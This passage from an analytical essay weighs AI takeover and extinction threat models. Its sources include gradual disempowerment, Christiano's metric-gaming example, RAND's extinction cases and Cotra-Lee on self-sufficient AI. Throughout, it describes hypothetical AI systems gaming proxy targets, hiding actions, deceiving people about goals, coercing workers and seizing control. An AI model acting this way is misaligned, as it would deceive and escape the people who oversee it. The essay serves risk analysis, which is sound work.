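and manual workers share 40 percent of output between them, as they would in a competitive market. If AI multiplies office work by 1.5, and displaced office staff double the number of manual workers, each manual worker's pay falls by about 16 percent. If AI multiplies office work by ten, pay rises to about 2.6 times its old level, because manual labour is now what the economy is short of. The numbers are invented, but they show that very capable AI without hands could make manual workers richer while it takes over every decision about what they do.

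In government, software could assess taxes, draft laws and interpret existing law for ministers. Elections could continue while the winners depended on AI for nearly everything they did. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, says Kulveit and colleagues fear an effective bureaucracy run by AI, with no working means of democratic participation. He adds that they expect an AI-enhanced security apparatus to prevent revolution. Software can search camera footage for protesters, but arresting them requires police officers or robots.

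AI needs no physical competence to replace people in culture, because songs, news, arguments and online friends are already digital. In *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, Tom Davidson of Forethought criticises the argument but praises its point that cultures have always had to keep people productive, and therefore alive. A belief that forbade farming, for example, would have died out with its believers. If AI makes human labour obsolete, that limit disappears. But as long as people do manual work such as repairing sewers, part of the limit remains, because a culture still has to leave enough of them fit and willing to do it.

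Changes in one system can speed up changes in the others. AI companies that earn most of a country's income can pay for lobbying, and a government that depends on their taxes has reason to listen. If AI also produces most of what people read, handing over more decisions to it may come to seem natural. The same links could also help people keep control, since voters with money can fund newspapers that expose lobbying. The argument therefore depends on an initial change strong enough to overcome these corrections, and the replacement of human labour is the obvious candidate.

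### Other accounts of slow failure

In the first part of *What failure looks like* (2019), AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argues that machine learning makes people better at getting whatever they can measure, which may differ from what they want. For example, a city might ask an AI to reduce reported crime, and the AI might find that the easiest way is to discourage victims from reporting. The city could add a survey of victims, but the AI would then learn to improve the survey results. In Christiano's scenario, as such systems come to run more of society, people find it harder to tell that something is wrong or to correct it.

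None of this requires robots, since people can carry out bad policies. But the changes are harder to make irreversible without robots. On AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI risk, Christiano said that people would eventually be unable to roll the changes back because almost all the "people" doing anything in the world, including AI systems, wouldn't want them to. But if electricians, lorry drivers and soldiers are still human, much of what gets done still depends on humans.

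Critch and Russell's production web, described earlier, needs robots only once its companies stop relying on people. Until then, AI managers direct human staff, and a company that ignores its software loses to a competitor. If the staff of one firm resisted, they would only bankrupt their employer, but the staff of a whole industry could resist by all stopping work together.

Atoosa Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) contrasts "decisive" catastrophes, such as a sudden takeover, with "accumulative" ones, in which smaller harms weaken society until it collapses after a shock it would once have survived. She compares this to climate change, where individually minor emissions add up to a major effect. In her 2040 scenario, criminals use networks of hijacked household devices to attack power grids, small laboratories use AI to make pathogens, fabricated media make public debate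 nearly impossible, and automation has eliminated almost 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025.

Software or people could do nearly all of that. The possible exception is maintenance, which the AI systems in her scenario handle themselves. This would take robots if it includes replacing broken chips. It is harder to show that the collapse would be permanent. Her diagram includes partial recoveries, so something would have to stop the last one.

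| Account | What goes wrong | Whether it needs robots |
|---|---|---|
| Kulveit and colleagues | Institutions stop needing people | Not in offices, lawmaking or media; yes to replace manual workers, soldiers and police |
| *What failure looks like*, first part | AI pursues measurable targets that differ from what people want | Not for the drift; probably to make it irreversible |
| Critch and Russell's production web | Companies run for one another's benefit | Not while AI manages human staff; yes for the closed loop |
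| Kasirzadeh | Smaller harms add up until a shock causes collapse | No, unless AI has to maintain its own hardware |
| Chin | AI displaces people from paid work until they can't afford to live | Yes, if manual jobs have to disappear too |

### Whether obedient AI would prevent the drift

Davidson thinks the most convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either rely on misaligned AI or end with a few people holding power. An AI that does what its user wants can warn her that she is losing influence, invest her savings and help her campaign for better laws. If everyone from voters to presidents has such an adviser, it is hard to see how they could all lose control without noticing.

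One reply is that a government's AI might serve the government as an institution rather than any particular person in it. In Britain, for example, officials still collect taxes in the king's name, but he has no say in how Parliament spends them. This example gives only limited support to the theory of a gradual drift, because English kings did not lose power quietly. Parliament's side beheaded Charles I in 1649, and James II fled an invasion in 1688. These cases suggest that rulers notice when they are losing power and that some of them fight.

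Davidson's objection is therefore strong against the claim that everyone loses control, including heads of state and the owners of AI companies, but much weaker against the claim that most people do. If a few people end up in charge, humanity has not lost control in the strict sense, but most people have. They may also have little to fall back on, since someone who loses her savings can go back to work only if somebody needs her work. Manual jobs also protect people in this way, because displaced accountants could at least retrain as plumbers.

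*Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that humans could begin to lose control before AI can do any job alone. People will first compete with teams of a person and an AI assistant. If those teams are more efficient, but their work reflects different values from those of people working without AI, the economy will reward work that fits human values less well. This requires neither robots nor independent agents. Working with an assistant could still go well if the person keeps exercising judgement, and the paper distinguishes disempowerment from deference. A patient who accepts a doctor's advice is not disempowered by doing so, and the same can be true of someone who accepts a model's advice.

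### Formal models and adoption data

Even if AI improves gradually, people may lose their jobs with little warning. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) models an economy in which firms can use human workers, machine workers or both. Under the model's assumptions, firms that use both reduce their human share gradually as AI improves. But if the economy has already split into all-human and all-machine firms, a small improvement can make the machine firms cheaper and put all the human firms out of business at once. Workers who had seen no decline in their own industry would then have little time to organise. The result concerns jobs, so a conclusion about disempowerment also requires a theory of how jobs give people political influence.

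Influence itself is much harder to quantify. Sienicki and Sienicki use a scale from 0, where people have no meaningful agency, to 1, where they have strong influence over civilisation. They present it as shorthand rather than a measurement, because someone has to decide which kinds of influence matter and whose interests count. A single number also hides how influence is distributed. A country where everyone has half a say might score 0.5, as might one where half the people have a full say and the rest have none, though the two countries have very different problems.

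*The Agentic Economy* (2026) finds measurable growth in organisations' use of AI, in investment and in data centres' electricity use. It also finds that the labour data don't support a simple claim that human work is disappearing. In its interpretation, people's work is moving towards supervision, judgement, accountability and the power to override a machine.

This may be good news, but the same data would also fit the early stages of disempowerment. A loan officer who reads ten of the software's recommendations a day and rejects two is supervising it, while one who has to approve five hundred a day is mostly just signing them, yet employment figures would count both as people with jobs. To distinguish them, researchers would need to know how often people overrule AI, whether their decisions stand, and what consequences they face for disagreeing. Figures on spending and adoption can show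 that the conditions for the drift are developing, but not that people are losing influence.

### The power to stop work

The best physical objection to gradual disempowerment is that as long as people do the manual work, they can refuse to do it. An AI that writes a country's laws and runs its banks still depends on power line crews, lorry drivers and the staff who replace failed cooling pumps. If all these workers stopped, its data centres would eventually stop too.

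More broadly, Jedlička objects that gradual scenarios include feedback that makes things worse but leave out feedback that would slow them down, such as protest. His examples of resistance are the Luddites, who broke textile machines in 1811 and 1812, the farm workers who destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, and the Hollywood writers who went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on the use of AI. He also notes that many of the workers AI now threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than earlier victims of automation. However, professionals who have already been replaced can march but not strike, because their employers no longer need their labour. The direct effects of machine-breaking were also often short-lived, as Jedlička acknowledges.

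The British coal miners' strikes of 1974 and 1984 show how powerful a strike can be and how an opponent can defeat one. In early 1974, most of Britain's electricity came from coal. The miners' action forced the government to limit many businesses to a three-day week, and the prime minister called an election and lost office. By the time the miners went on strike again in 1984, the government had stockpiled coal and could burn more oil. Many miners in Nottinghamshire kept working, and large numbers of police kept the pits open. The strike collapsed after a year. The miners had the same skills as in 1974, but the country could manage without the strikers for much longer.

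An economy run by AI could weaken strikes in similar ways, first by dividing workers. Jedlička expects some people's livelihoods to depend on AI companies, and thinks they could form an "AI-loyalist" bloc against those whom AI has displaced. Manual workers might well be loyalists if AI has made them scarce and well paid. This division could prevent a general strike for a long time, but it doesn't remove the power to strike. A small group in the right place, such as the crews who maintain a region's power lines, can do a lot of damage without majority support.

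Workers can also be easy to replace individually even when they are indispensable as a group. In Qatar, foreigners make up more than nine-tenths of the workforce and do almost all the manual labour, yet have almost no political power. If a labourer complains, the state can deport him and his employer can hire another from abroad. Office workers who had lost their jobs to AI could provide a similar supply of replacements. But it takes years to train someone to repair high-voltage lines, so line crews would be much harder to replace than building labourers. Qatar's system also relies on human police officers, who could refuse orders.

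Finally, AI systems that control pay and information could make it hard for workers to organise. An AI employer could offer raises to likely leaders, detect when staff discuss a strike online, and send each worker a different argument for staying at work. Some workers might be attached to an AI companion and side with it. Such influence would hinder a national movement more than a dispute in one depot, where people can talk face to face. It also gets harder to conceal once pay stops arriving or the police turn up.

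A more basic problem is that strikers need something to demand. If hospitals, payments and food deliveries depend on AI, switching it off would hurt the strikers' own families, and both sides would know it. They could demand that people take back particular decisions one at a time, but after thirty years of AI management, few people might know how to make those decisions. International competition makes this worse, because a country that slows down may lose business to one that doesn't. Jedlička replies that countries will not all move together. He thinks the European Union's labour protections and the Chinese state's control over companies could both send AI down different paths from the American one. Any country that kept its human expertise could help others recover theirs.

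### Severe or permanent

Automating office work and decisions seems enough to take away people's influence, even without robots. It could leave them with elections that change little, managers they can't question and laws that nobody has read in full.

That loss of control is much harder to make permanent while people do the manual work, because refusing to do it gives them a way to regain control, though perhaps a slow one. Russian serfs did nearly all the farm work in their country and still remained bound to their landlords for more than two hundred years, but their landlords could never do without them. Serfdom ended in 1861, partly because the tsar feared a revolt.

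Cognitive automation alone could make the loss of control severe and very long-lasting, but there is no good argument yet that it could make the loss permanent. The permanent version fits class 1 if we assume people would never use their power to stop work, because they were comfortable, divided or too dependent on AI. It fits class 2 if we count that power, even unused, as a realistic way back, since only machines that do the manual work would remove it. The milder, reversible loss is class 1 under either assumption.

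This gives critics a sound reason to doubt that AI without physical skill could permanently end human control, but it is less reassuring about the period before robots gain that skill. People whose institutions had already stopped responding to them would have little say in whether robots took over the work that still gave them some power.

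## Extinction and the need for AI that can maintain itself

An AI that ran the economy would still depend on line crews and lorry drivers, who could stop it by refusing to work. It would also stop if it killed them. Extinction is harder than takeover, which can leave people alive to do the physical work. Whatever causes extinction has to reach everyone, including people on remote islands, and if the AI is to outlive humanity, it has to replace everything people do to keep it running.

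Today's systems are a long way from either. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers them incapable even of causing a loss of human control. To do that, AI would have to get much better at planning over long periods, hiding its actions and resisting attempts to shut it down.

### Why killing everyone would stop the AI

Yudkowsky once wrote that losing a conflict with a very capable AI would be at least as deadly as everyone on Earth dropping dead in the same second. AI Impacts, a research project on the long-term effects of AI, replies that if this happened in anything like today's society, the AI would probably doom itself as well. Data centres rely on the power grid, and power stations need people to run them and to make and fit replacement parts. The chips last about five to seven years, and replacing them takes one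 of the world's most complicated supply chains. Each step depends on a few companies in different parts of the world, and their engineers learn much of what they know through apprenticeship.

Electricity would probably fail first. Large power stations tend to shut down automatically when something goes wrong and nobody responds, and backup generators at a data centre typically have enough fuel for a few days.

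Chips look like the less urgent problem, because an AI could run on a small part of the world's stock and keep the rest as spares. If $N$ chips survive, the AI needs $n$ of them at a time, and each lasts $L$ years in use, the stock lasts

$$T = \frac{L\,N}{n}$$

years. A million chips that last six years each, with 10,000 running at once, would last 600 years on paper. Electronics also decay in storage, so the real figure would be much lower, but a few decades doesn't seem absurd. A reader of the AI Impacts post complained that it overstates the AI's difficulties by missing obvious partial solutions, and a store of spares is probably one of them. Something would still have to take out each dead chip, fit a new one and keep the power on, so the AI would need at least a few capable robots on the day people died.

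A very intelligent AI might work out the rest of the supply chain for itself. AI Impacts accepts this, but argues that the AI couldn't be confident without testing its skills first. Better robot hands would help, but making chips also takes skills that most people lack. Testing also risks discovery, because people are much more likely to notice an AI running its own chip factory than to notice it deceiving them about its goals, which may be very hard to detect. The AI could instead persuade or force the existing experts to keep working, but it would then need the cooperation of people in many countries, which is harder to get than the cooperation of a few people it has picked.

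An AI that cares about the distant future has a strong reason to keep people alive until it can manage without them. That reason doesn't apply to an AI that is indifferent to its own survival. AI Impacts acknowledges this, noting that some people commit murder-suicide, but adds that an AI without long-term goals would have less reason to seek power or kill everyone. That is a fair point about the AI's own motives, but it doesn't cover people who are set on destruction, such as a cult that wants the world to end.

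The AI's dependence on people could be an obstacle even for a cult like that. Most ways of killing nearly everyone leave survivors, and if the plan relies on AI to find them, the AI has to keep working after the power stations have lost their staff.

### RAND's three cases

People who fear that AI could cause human extinction often have trouble explaining how. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic because he thought AI companies were acting irresponsibly, has admitted that it is "very difficult to convey specific scenarios", according to the Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026). The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, tried to describe such scenarios in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, published in May 2025.

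In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, project leader Michael Vermeer describes how his team of three tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They considered only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try to, and they didn't count societal collapse as extinction.

Vermeer's team first considered nuclear war and concluded that some people would most likely survive even if an AI launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads. People are too numerous and too spread out for the explosions to hit them all, and there aren't enough warheads to irradiate all usable farmland. Even if the AI aimed at the places with the most to burn, the fires would produce less ash than the impact that wiped out the dinosaurs. According to the Los Angeles Times, RAND also thought that strict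 safeguards made it impossible "at present" for AI to cause any use of nuclear weapons, though this could change if governments gave AI a role in the chain of decisions or if it gained unauthorised access.

Not everyone agrees about how many people would survive. Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* (2026) reports on a study in *The Lancet* that describes nuclear war as an unlikely but possible cause of human extinction this century.

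The second case was an engineered pandemic. Out of a world population of about 8.2 billion, a disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave

$$8.2 \times 10^9 \times (1 - 0.9999) = 820{,}000$$

survivors. A city of a million would have about a hundred people left. Vermeer thinks a few thousand people could eventually revive the species, and getting the total down to 4,100 would take a death rate of 99.99995 percent.

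This calculation assumes that everyone catches the disease. If one person in a thousand avoids infection, 8.2 million people survive even if the disease kills everyone it infects. Isolation protected American Samoa during the 1918 influenza pandemic. It kept ships out and recorded no deaths, while neighbouring Western Samoa let one in and lost about a fifth of its people. Vermeer's team thought that a combination of pathogens could probably come close to 100 percent lethality, so they saw communities that isolate themselves as the main obstacle to extinction.

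Something would have to reach those communities after most of the world's people had died. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the RAND report's view that by then the infrastructure AI depends on "would almost certainly shut down". The report also says that an AI would need either people's help or "generally capable robotics" to act on the physical world. Before the pandemic, people could supply that help, and in RAND's scenario humans carry out the attack. Afterwards, few people would be left to recruit, and presumably even fewer would agree to hunt down the others, so the AI would need robots. RAND couldn't determine whether the scenario is a likely extinction risk but wouldn't rule it out.

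A separate RAND paper warns that millions of robots might one day be "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI. How much the robots would help the AI depends on what they can do. For example, a warehouse robot can't sail to an island.

The third case was deliberate global heating. Vermeer thinks ordinary climate change wouldn't cause extinction, because people could move as far as the poles. But industry can make gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. He estimates that a few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the weight of plastic the world makes in a year, would make the whole Earth uninhabitable.

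Hiding an industry of that size would be extremely difficult. Producing 300 million tonnes over 30 years would mean making 10 million tonnes a year. In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas that damages the ozone layer, had been about 13,000 tonnes a year higher since 2012 than before, and within a year they had traced much of the increase to eastern China. The secret industry would match that increase if it leaked about 0.13 percent of its output. But the scientists took several years to notice the CFC-11, and an AI that controlled the monitoring could gain more time. RAND calls this case a true extinction threat but says it is unclear what AI would contribute.

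### The four capabilities

From these cases, Vermeer's team drew up four things an AI would need:

1. It would have to have the objective of causing extinction.
2. It would have to control the physical systems that create the threat, such as missile launchers or chemical plants.
3. It would have to persuade people to help, and hide what it was doing for long enough.
4. It would have to keep operating without people to maintain it.

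According to Scientific American, the team concluded that the attempt would fail if any of the four were missing. Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps without meaning to.

The second capability may need only software, if the machines are already connected, and the third brings in people to do what software can't. The fourth, survival without people, requires robots, but it doesn't seem equally necessary in every case. Vermeer includes it because somebody would have to take further action once society had begun to collapse, whereas gases would go on heating the planet for centuries without any. The Sociable lists only large-scale manufacturing, concealment and the objective itself as minimum requirements for the heating case.

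| Case | Why some people might survive | Whether AI must keep running after society collapses |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Too few warheads for a dispersed population | RAND found no plausible route to extinction |
| Pandemic | Isolated communities avoid infection | Probably, to reach those communities |
| Global heating | No refuge if enough gas escapes | Apparently not, once the gas is in the air |

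An attacker who doesn't care about surviving may be able to cause extinction using human workers instead of robots. Chemical workers would make the gas under some pretext, and nobody would have to maintain anything afterwards. The plan would require keeping an enormous secret for years, which is a much stronger reason to doubt it than any limits in an AI's grasp of physics.

Extinction may also not require the first capability, the intent to cause it. RAND says extinction isn't plausible in its three cases unless someone is trying to cause it. But in Critch and Russell's production web, robot-run companies could make the planet unlivable without intending to kill anyone. That scenario requires machines that can run an economy by themselves, so it demands more physical competence than one in which extinction is intended.

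### Taking control first

RAND's cases start with people still in charge and an AI that has to kill them all despite their efforts to stop it. Critics object that conquerors seldom work this way. In May 1940 German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, and the Netherlands, a country of about 9 million, surrendered almost at once. On this view, an AI would only have to show that resistance was hopeless to take control. It could then kill people by any method and take as long as it wanted.

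The example shows that gaining control can take little killing, but it doesn't show that an AI could do the same without soldiers. The bombing came on the fifth day of an invasion, when German troops already held part of the country, and the occupation that followed relied on soldiers and Dutch officials.

If an AI did gain control, though, its dependence on people would be a much weaker safeguard. AI Impacts argues that an AI couldn't practise running chip factories without people noticing, but noticing helps only while people can still respond. An AI in control could order people to build robots and teach the robots every job in the supply chain. Cotra likewise thinks AI systems could plausibly take over and keep firm control while still relying on humans for key physical tasks.

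The critics add that a ruler can order one group to kill another, even with simple weapons. In Rwanda in 1994, people killed more than half a million of their neighbours in about a hundred days, many of them with machetes. But this method can't kill everyone, because the killers survive. Something else would have to kill the last group, and for the AI to keep running afterwards, it would first have to replace whatever work that group did.

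A scenario in which the AI takes control first and kills people later is therefore a good reply to RAND's picture of a sudden attack. The AI would still need self-maintaining machines, but it would need them later and have time to get them, provided that people don't take back control in the meantime.

### Self-sufficient AI and two forecasts

In January 2026 Cotra, who works at METR, defined this missing ability in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. She used "self-sufficient AI" to mean AI systems and their supporting infrastructure that could together maintain and copy themselves indefinitely if every human died. The infrastructure includes the chips, the industries that make and power them, and the robots that look after those industries.

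The word "indefinitely" makes this a demanding standard, because the AI systems would have to do more than keep existing machines running. To grow, they could at first make their software more efficient and fit more copies onto the same chips, but eventually they would need more hardware. They would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build power stations and other buildings. Over longer periods, they would also have to find new materials when old sources ran out, cope with their own pollution, and protect themselves from dangers such as geomagnetic storms, which can damage power grids.

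The definition also depends on what people have built. An AI might be capable of running a power station through robots, but if human crews were still doing that work when everyone died, it might not get the robots in place before the grid failed. Cotra doubts that the gap between what AI can do and what it is used for would last more than a couple of years, because AI companies and chipmakers would race to automate their own work. There might be a confusing period in which people do odd jobs throughout the supply chain and nobody knows whether the machines could manage without them.

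Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI might exist within five years of her post, and that it more likely than not will within ten, by early 2036. In their debate, Lee gives it less than a 10 percent chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he puts the chance that it never happens at 10 or 20 percent.

Lee's pessimism comes partly from watching simpler robots. Six years before the debate, he reported on a company whose wheeled robots delivered lunches along pavements. The robots worked well and seemed about to spread everywhere. The company has since grown a great deal, but most places still have no such robots, and he suspects the reasons are maintenance costs and low profits on each delivery. Lee and Cotra disagree about whether robots could maintain themselves and whether AI would know how to run everything, as well as about how fast robot production could grow, which the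 next section covers.

### Repairs

A human body can work for decades and heals when cut. Lee contrasts it with a robot that has to go back to the factory after a week because its elbow motor has worn out. He thinks human hands in particular may keep an advantage over steel and plastic. He compares this to flight, where engineers can build a jet but not a mechanical bird that is as efficient as a real one and can land on a branch.

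A simple ratio shows why repairs matter so much. Suppose a robot works for $U$ hours between breakdowns, and each repair takes $r$ hours of robot labour, including the work of making and delivering the spare part. The share of all robot labour that goes on repairs is then

$$\frac{r}{U}.$$

A robot that works around the clock and breaks down weekly has $U = 168$. If each repair takes 17 hours, the robots spend about a tenth of their time repairing one another and can spend the rest working on power lines and chip factories. If each repair takes 170 hours, they can't keep up with their own breakdowns. A robot that needs this much repair is just expensive while people make the parts and do the repairs, but without people the robot population would shrink to zero.

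Cotra suspects that poor control software holds back today's humanoid robots more than poor bodies do. If so, better AI would improve existing robots, and might lower $r$ and raise $U$ without new hardware. Recent robot tests give her some support, since GPT-6 Astra did far better than an earlier model using the same simulated arms. But tests that last a few minutes provide little evidence about how motors wear out, and Lee has the stronger case on durability. He concedes that clumsy robots could do most tasks if they were cheap and reliable enough, perhaps with bigger knobs on the machines they operate.

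Lee and Cotra also disagree about the last few percent of the work. Lee expects companies to keep buying specialised machines that do 95 to 99 percent of a job and hiring a person for the rest, such as carrying a box of parts to a robot that can't walk. This makes good business sense and would leave AI dependent on people almost everywhere. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over many of these remaining tasks at around the same time, much as language models learned coding, conversation and essay writing together.

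She thinks robots are not the only possibility, because very advanced AI might direct laboratory research that led to tiny, partly biological machines able to copy themselves. Lee accepts that this could happen but thinks it would probably take decades. Nobody has built such machines, so there is little evidence to show which view is right.

### Know-how

Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories. His reason is that thousands of workers know things like which settings stop a particular machine from causing a particular fault. An AI that inherited the factories would have the same problem.

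Cotra answers that companies would already have trained AI on this know-how, since automating the work would be profitable, and that future AI may learn new tasks much as a capable person would, by reading, trying, doing badly and improving. Lee questions how profitable this would be, because if a factory wouldn't run much faster without its staff, the owner would save only their wages. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, replies that a shortage of trained staff makes it hard to build new factories elsewhere, and Cotra adds that chip production is already struggling to keep up with demand from AI companies.

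The profit argument seems right for chip factories but weaker for the thousands of small suppliers behind them, where automating one unusual job might save very little. For those suppliers, Cotra has to rely on AI that learns quickly. The biology tests described earlier give mixed evidence for this. Models had picked up a good deal of practical know-how from text, but novices' wrong choices went unnoticed until the work failed. Mistakes in chipmaking could also go unnoticed, because a chip goes through hundreds of steps before anyone can test it fully.

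Learning by trial and error is also a reasonable plan only while people are there to keep the AI's power running. It is much riskier if everyone has just died and spare parts are running out. An AI that cared about its survival would therefore want to finish learning while people were still alive, and AI Impacts' point about being noticed would then apply unless the AI was already in control.

### How many people AI depends on

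Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people are currently needed to sustain the world's AI systems. They include workers at chip factories and power stations, miners, drivers, and the people who supply them with parts. If the figure is 30 million, about one person in 270 has a job that AI depends on. Nobody could secretly recruit or threaten that many people in the right jobs around the world.

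If the number fell to a few thousand, Cotra says, a small number of coerced people or willing defectors would become a serious concern. A few thousand is about one person in two million, and groups of that size have followed leaders who hoped for the end of the world. Aum Shinrikyo had around 10,000 members in Japan in 1995. An AI with enough robots for most jobs could use such a group for the rest, giving each member a camera and an earpiece and telling them what to do. Members wouldn't need rare skills if the AI had the knowledge.

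Killing almost everyone while keeping the AI running would then be a human-mediated scenario, although a great many robots would still have to do most of the work. It wouldn't strictly be extinction. Vermeer estimates that a few thousand survivors could revive the species, so the human helpers alone might be enough. To kill them too and keep running, the AI would need fully self-sufficient machines. The safeguard that AI Impacts describes would protect only the very few people the AI still needed.

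Lee doubts that the number could fall so far before robots can do nearly everything. Someone has to climb telephone poles and crawl under floors to connect cables, and if a mine in Chile supplies an essential material, someone has to work there. He thinks a society run by AI might need a workforce of tens of millions, though he isn't sure of the figure. Cotra imagines millions of robots, with people only "around the edges".

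Scale may explain part of the difference. An AI content with one data centre and a warehouse of spare chips would need far fewer people for the first few years than one that wanted to keep expanding. But it couldn't reduce the number of people in proportion to its scale, because a chip factory needs most of its suppliers whether it makes a thousand chips or a million.

Nobody seems to know how many people AI still depends on. Cotra would like someone to map the whole supply chain, work out which tasks people still do, and estimate how many of those people could die without affecting the AI. Repeating this every year would show whether AI's dependence on people was shrinking, well before that dependence ended.

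## How fast robots and factories could replace human hands

Before an AI could do without people, machines would have to take over nearly all the work that keeps it running. They can currently do much less of that work than one might infer from robot sales.

### Robots at work in late 2026

Humanoids, robots with a roughly human shape that can work in places designed for people, get most of the attention, but counts of them vary widely. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), an industry body, counted about 7,000 sales for professional use in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide* (2026). The research firm IDC counted around 18,000 shipments of all kinds that year, as CGTN (2026) reports. For the first half of 2026, Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share*, gives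 IDC's count as nearly 25,000, while Tao and Zhang (2026), in *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units*, cite a Chinese industry report's figure of more than 40,000 from China alone. Some of the disagreement is over whether to include robots on wheels. Unitree, a Chinese company best known for two-legged robots, complains that its rival Agibot counts them as humanoids, according to El Diario Web's *Se triplicaron los envíos de robots humanoides en un año* (2026).

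Whichever count is right, few of these robots do useful physical work. The research firm Interact Analysis estimates that only about 10 percent of the more than 20,000 humanoids built in 2025 went into real-world use, mostly in small trials, according to Wiley Industry News' *The market for humanoid robots is growing rapidly* (2026). Another firm, Counterpoint Research, classed 33.6 percent of shipments in the first half of 2026 as entertainment, 27 percent as research and data collection, 19 percent as guiding visitors, 12.8 percent as manufacturing and 4.9 percent as logistics, according to El Diario Web. A rival firm puts "industrial and commercial applications" at more than 70 percent, according to WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026). The two firms could both be right if "commercial" includes entertainment, because Counterpoint's listed uses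 other than research and data collection also total about 70 percent.

Carmakers are among the keenest customers, but the IFR's secretary general told Reuters that each is testing only a handful to a few dozen humanoids. At a BMW plant in South Carolina, robots from the American company Figure AI fetch parts and put them on trolleys. A BMW vice-president says they are still slower than people but improving quickly, according to JawaPos' *Robot Humanoid Mulai Masuk Pabrik Mobil, Benarkah Lebih Efisien daripada Manusia?* (2026), which retells a New York Times report. Factories already had 5 million ordinary industrial robots in 2025, according to IFR's *117,000 Transport and logistics’ robots lead as top application* (2026). Most of these are arms that repeat one job in one place. They weld car bodies very well, but about 80 percent of final assembly, when seats, dashboards and wheels are fitted,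 still isn't automated, according to Antena 3's *Noua revoluție industrială. Roboții devin principalii „muncitori” în fabrici*.

Independent figures on reliability are hard to find. Kommersant's *IFR* (2026) mentions two examples that appear to come from the companies themselves. The battery maker CATL has a robot that plugs in connectors with more than 99 percent accuracy, and several Figure robots sorted parcels for about 200 hours, or a little over eight days, without an operator stepping in. Both jobs are repetitive. IFR's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026) says that most humanoids still do specialised work and often need teleoperation. Teleoperated robots don't replace human workers, because a person has to steer them from a distance.

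Prices are falling, but a low price often means a less capable robot. IDC's figures for 2025 imply an average price of about $24,000, but that includes many small machines for shows and laboratories. Kommersant reported that estimates of production cost that year ran to hundreds of thousands of dollars. Ben Armstrong, who studies manufacturing at MIT, has warned that a humanoid can be a million-dollar solution to a hundred-dollar problem. The IFR also sees no strong business case yet, particularly in factories.

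Companies are planning to deploy humanoid robots anyway. Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026) describes a four-year warehouse programme that depends on successful trials. GXO, the warehouse operator, employs roughly 150,000 people, so even 1,000 robots would be a small addition. Forecasts of worldwide humanoid shipments in 2030 range from half a million to 1.2 million. The higher figure is about twice the number of ordinary industrial robots that factories installed in 2025.

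### Hands and touch

Brooks, the roboticist, doubts that the current approach will ever produce a skilled hand. In a September 2025 essay on humanoid dexterity, he argued that companies are training robots on the wrong kind of data. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, and people rely on them more than they realise. He described an experiment in which someone with numbed fingertips took about four times as long as usual to light a match. A video of someone lighting a match doesn't record what the fingertips felt. He added that AI learned to handle speech and images only after engineers had spent decades working out how to capture them, and that nobody has done this for touch.

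Robot companies partly agree with Brooks. The Los Angeles Times' *The robot puppeteers of Silicon Valley* (2026) describes a man in San Francisco who steers mechanical arms to pour the same cup of coffee hundreds of times, because video doesn't capture the exact torque, force and grip that a robot hand needs. His employer charges up to $1,000 an hour for the data. At that price, 100,000 hours would cost $100 million, which robotics companies could afford, since they attracted about $10 billion of investment in 2026. They can buy more recordings, but the recordings will lack whatever the robots' sensors can't detect, so Brooks's argument is more convincing about the sensors in robot hands than about the supply of data.

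Surgery gives a reason to doubt that touch is indispensable. For about two decades, the most widely used surgical robots gave surgeons no sense of touch, and they learned to judge from the picture how hard they were pulling. A good enough controller can evidently do delicate work with numb tools. (Brooks could fairly answer that surgeons have spent a lifetime learning with their own hands what the picture means.)

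He also expects successful robots to have wheels and simple grippers, and not to look much like people. If he is right, humanoids could disappoint their investors while other machines take over a lot of manual work.

### AI that directs human workers

AI might be able to increase physical production considerably even without good robots. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which its publisher Forethought calls a rough research note, examines how fast production could grow once AI can do all the thinking. It describes a progression from AI directing human workers, to factories that run without people, to nanotechnology (machines built on the scale of atoms).

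While people still do the work, they might wear phones with cameras and microphones so that AI can advise each of them in real time. The AI would also reorganise factories and coordinate large projects. Forethought estimates that better advice would make workers about 2 times as productive, better management would make firms about 3 times as productive, and former office staff taking manual jobs would make the workforce about 2 times as large. Multiplied together,

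$$2 \times 3 \times 2 = 12,$$

which Forethought rounds down to a tenfold increase in output.

The first two numbers come from studies of how much the best workers and firms differ from the average. The third is harder to believe. Manual workers already far outnumber office workers worldwide, so moving every office worker into a manual job wouldn't double the manual workforce. Even perfect advice also can't help a steelworker get more steel out of a furnace that is already full. Tenfold growth without a lot of new equipment therefore looks optimistic.

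This stage needs no robots, so any catastrophe that depends on it would need people to carry it out. It could also make strikes less effective, because live instructions might let unskilled replacements do strikers' jobs, at least where those jobs take more knowledge than practice.

### Factories that build factories

The next stage begins when machines can do every physical job, including making more machines. Factories make parts for machines that make parts for other machines, so the network as a whole can reproduce without any single robot having to copy itself. Forethought estimates how long the network would take to double in size, assuming present-day technology and AI that controls robots as well as people control their bodies.

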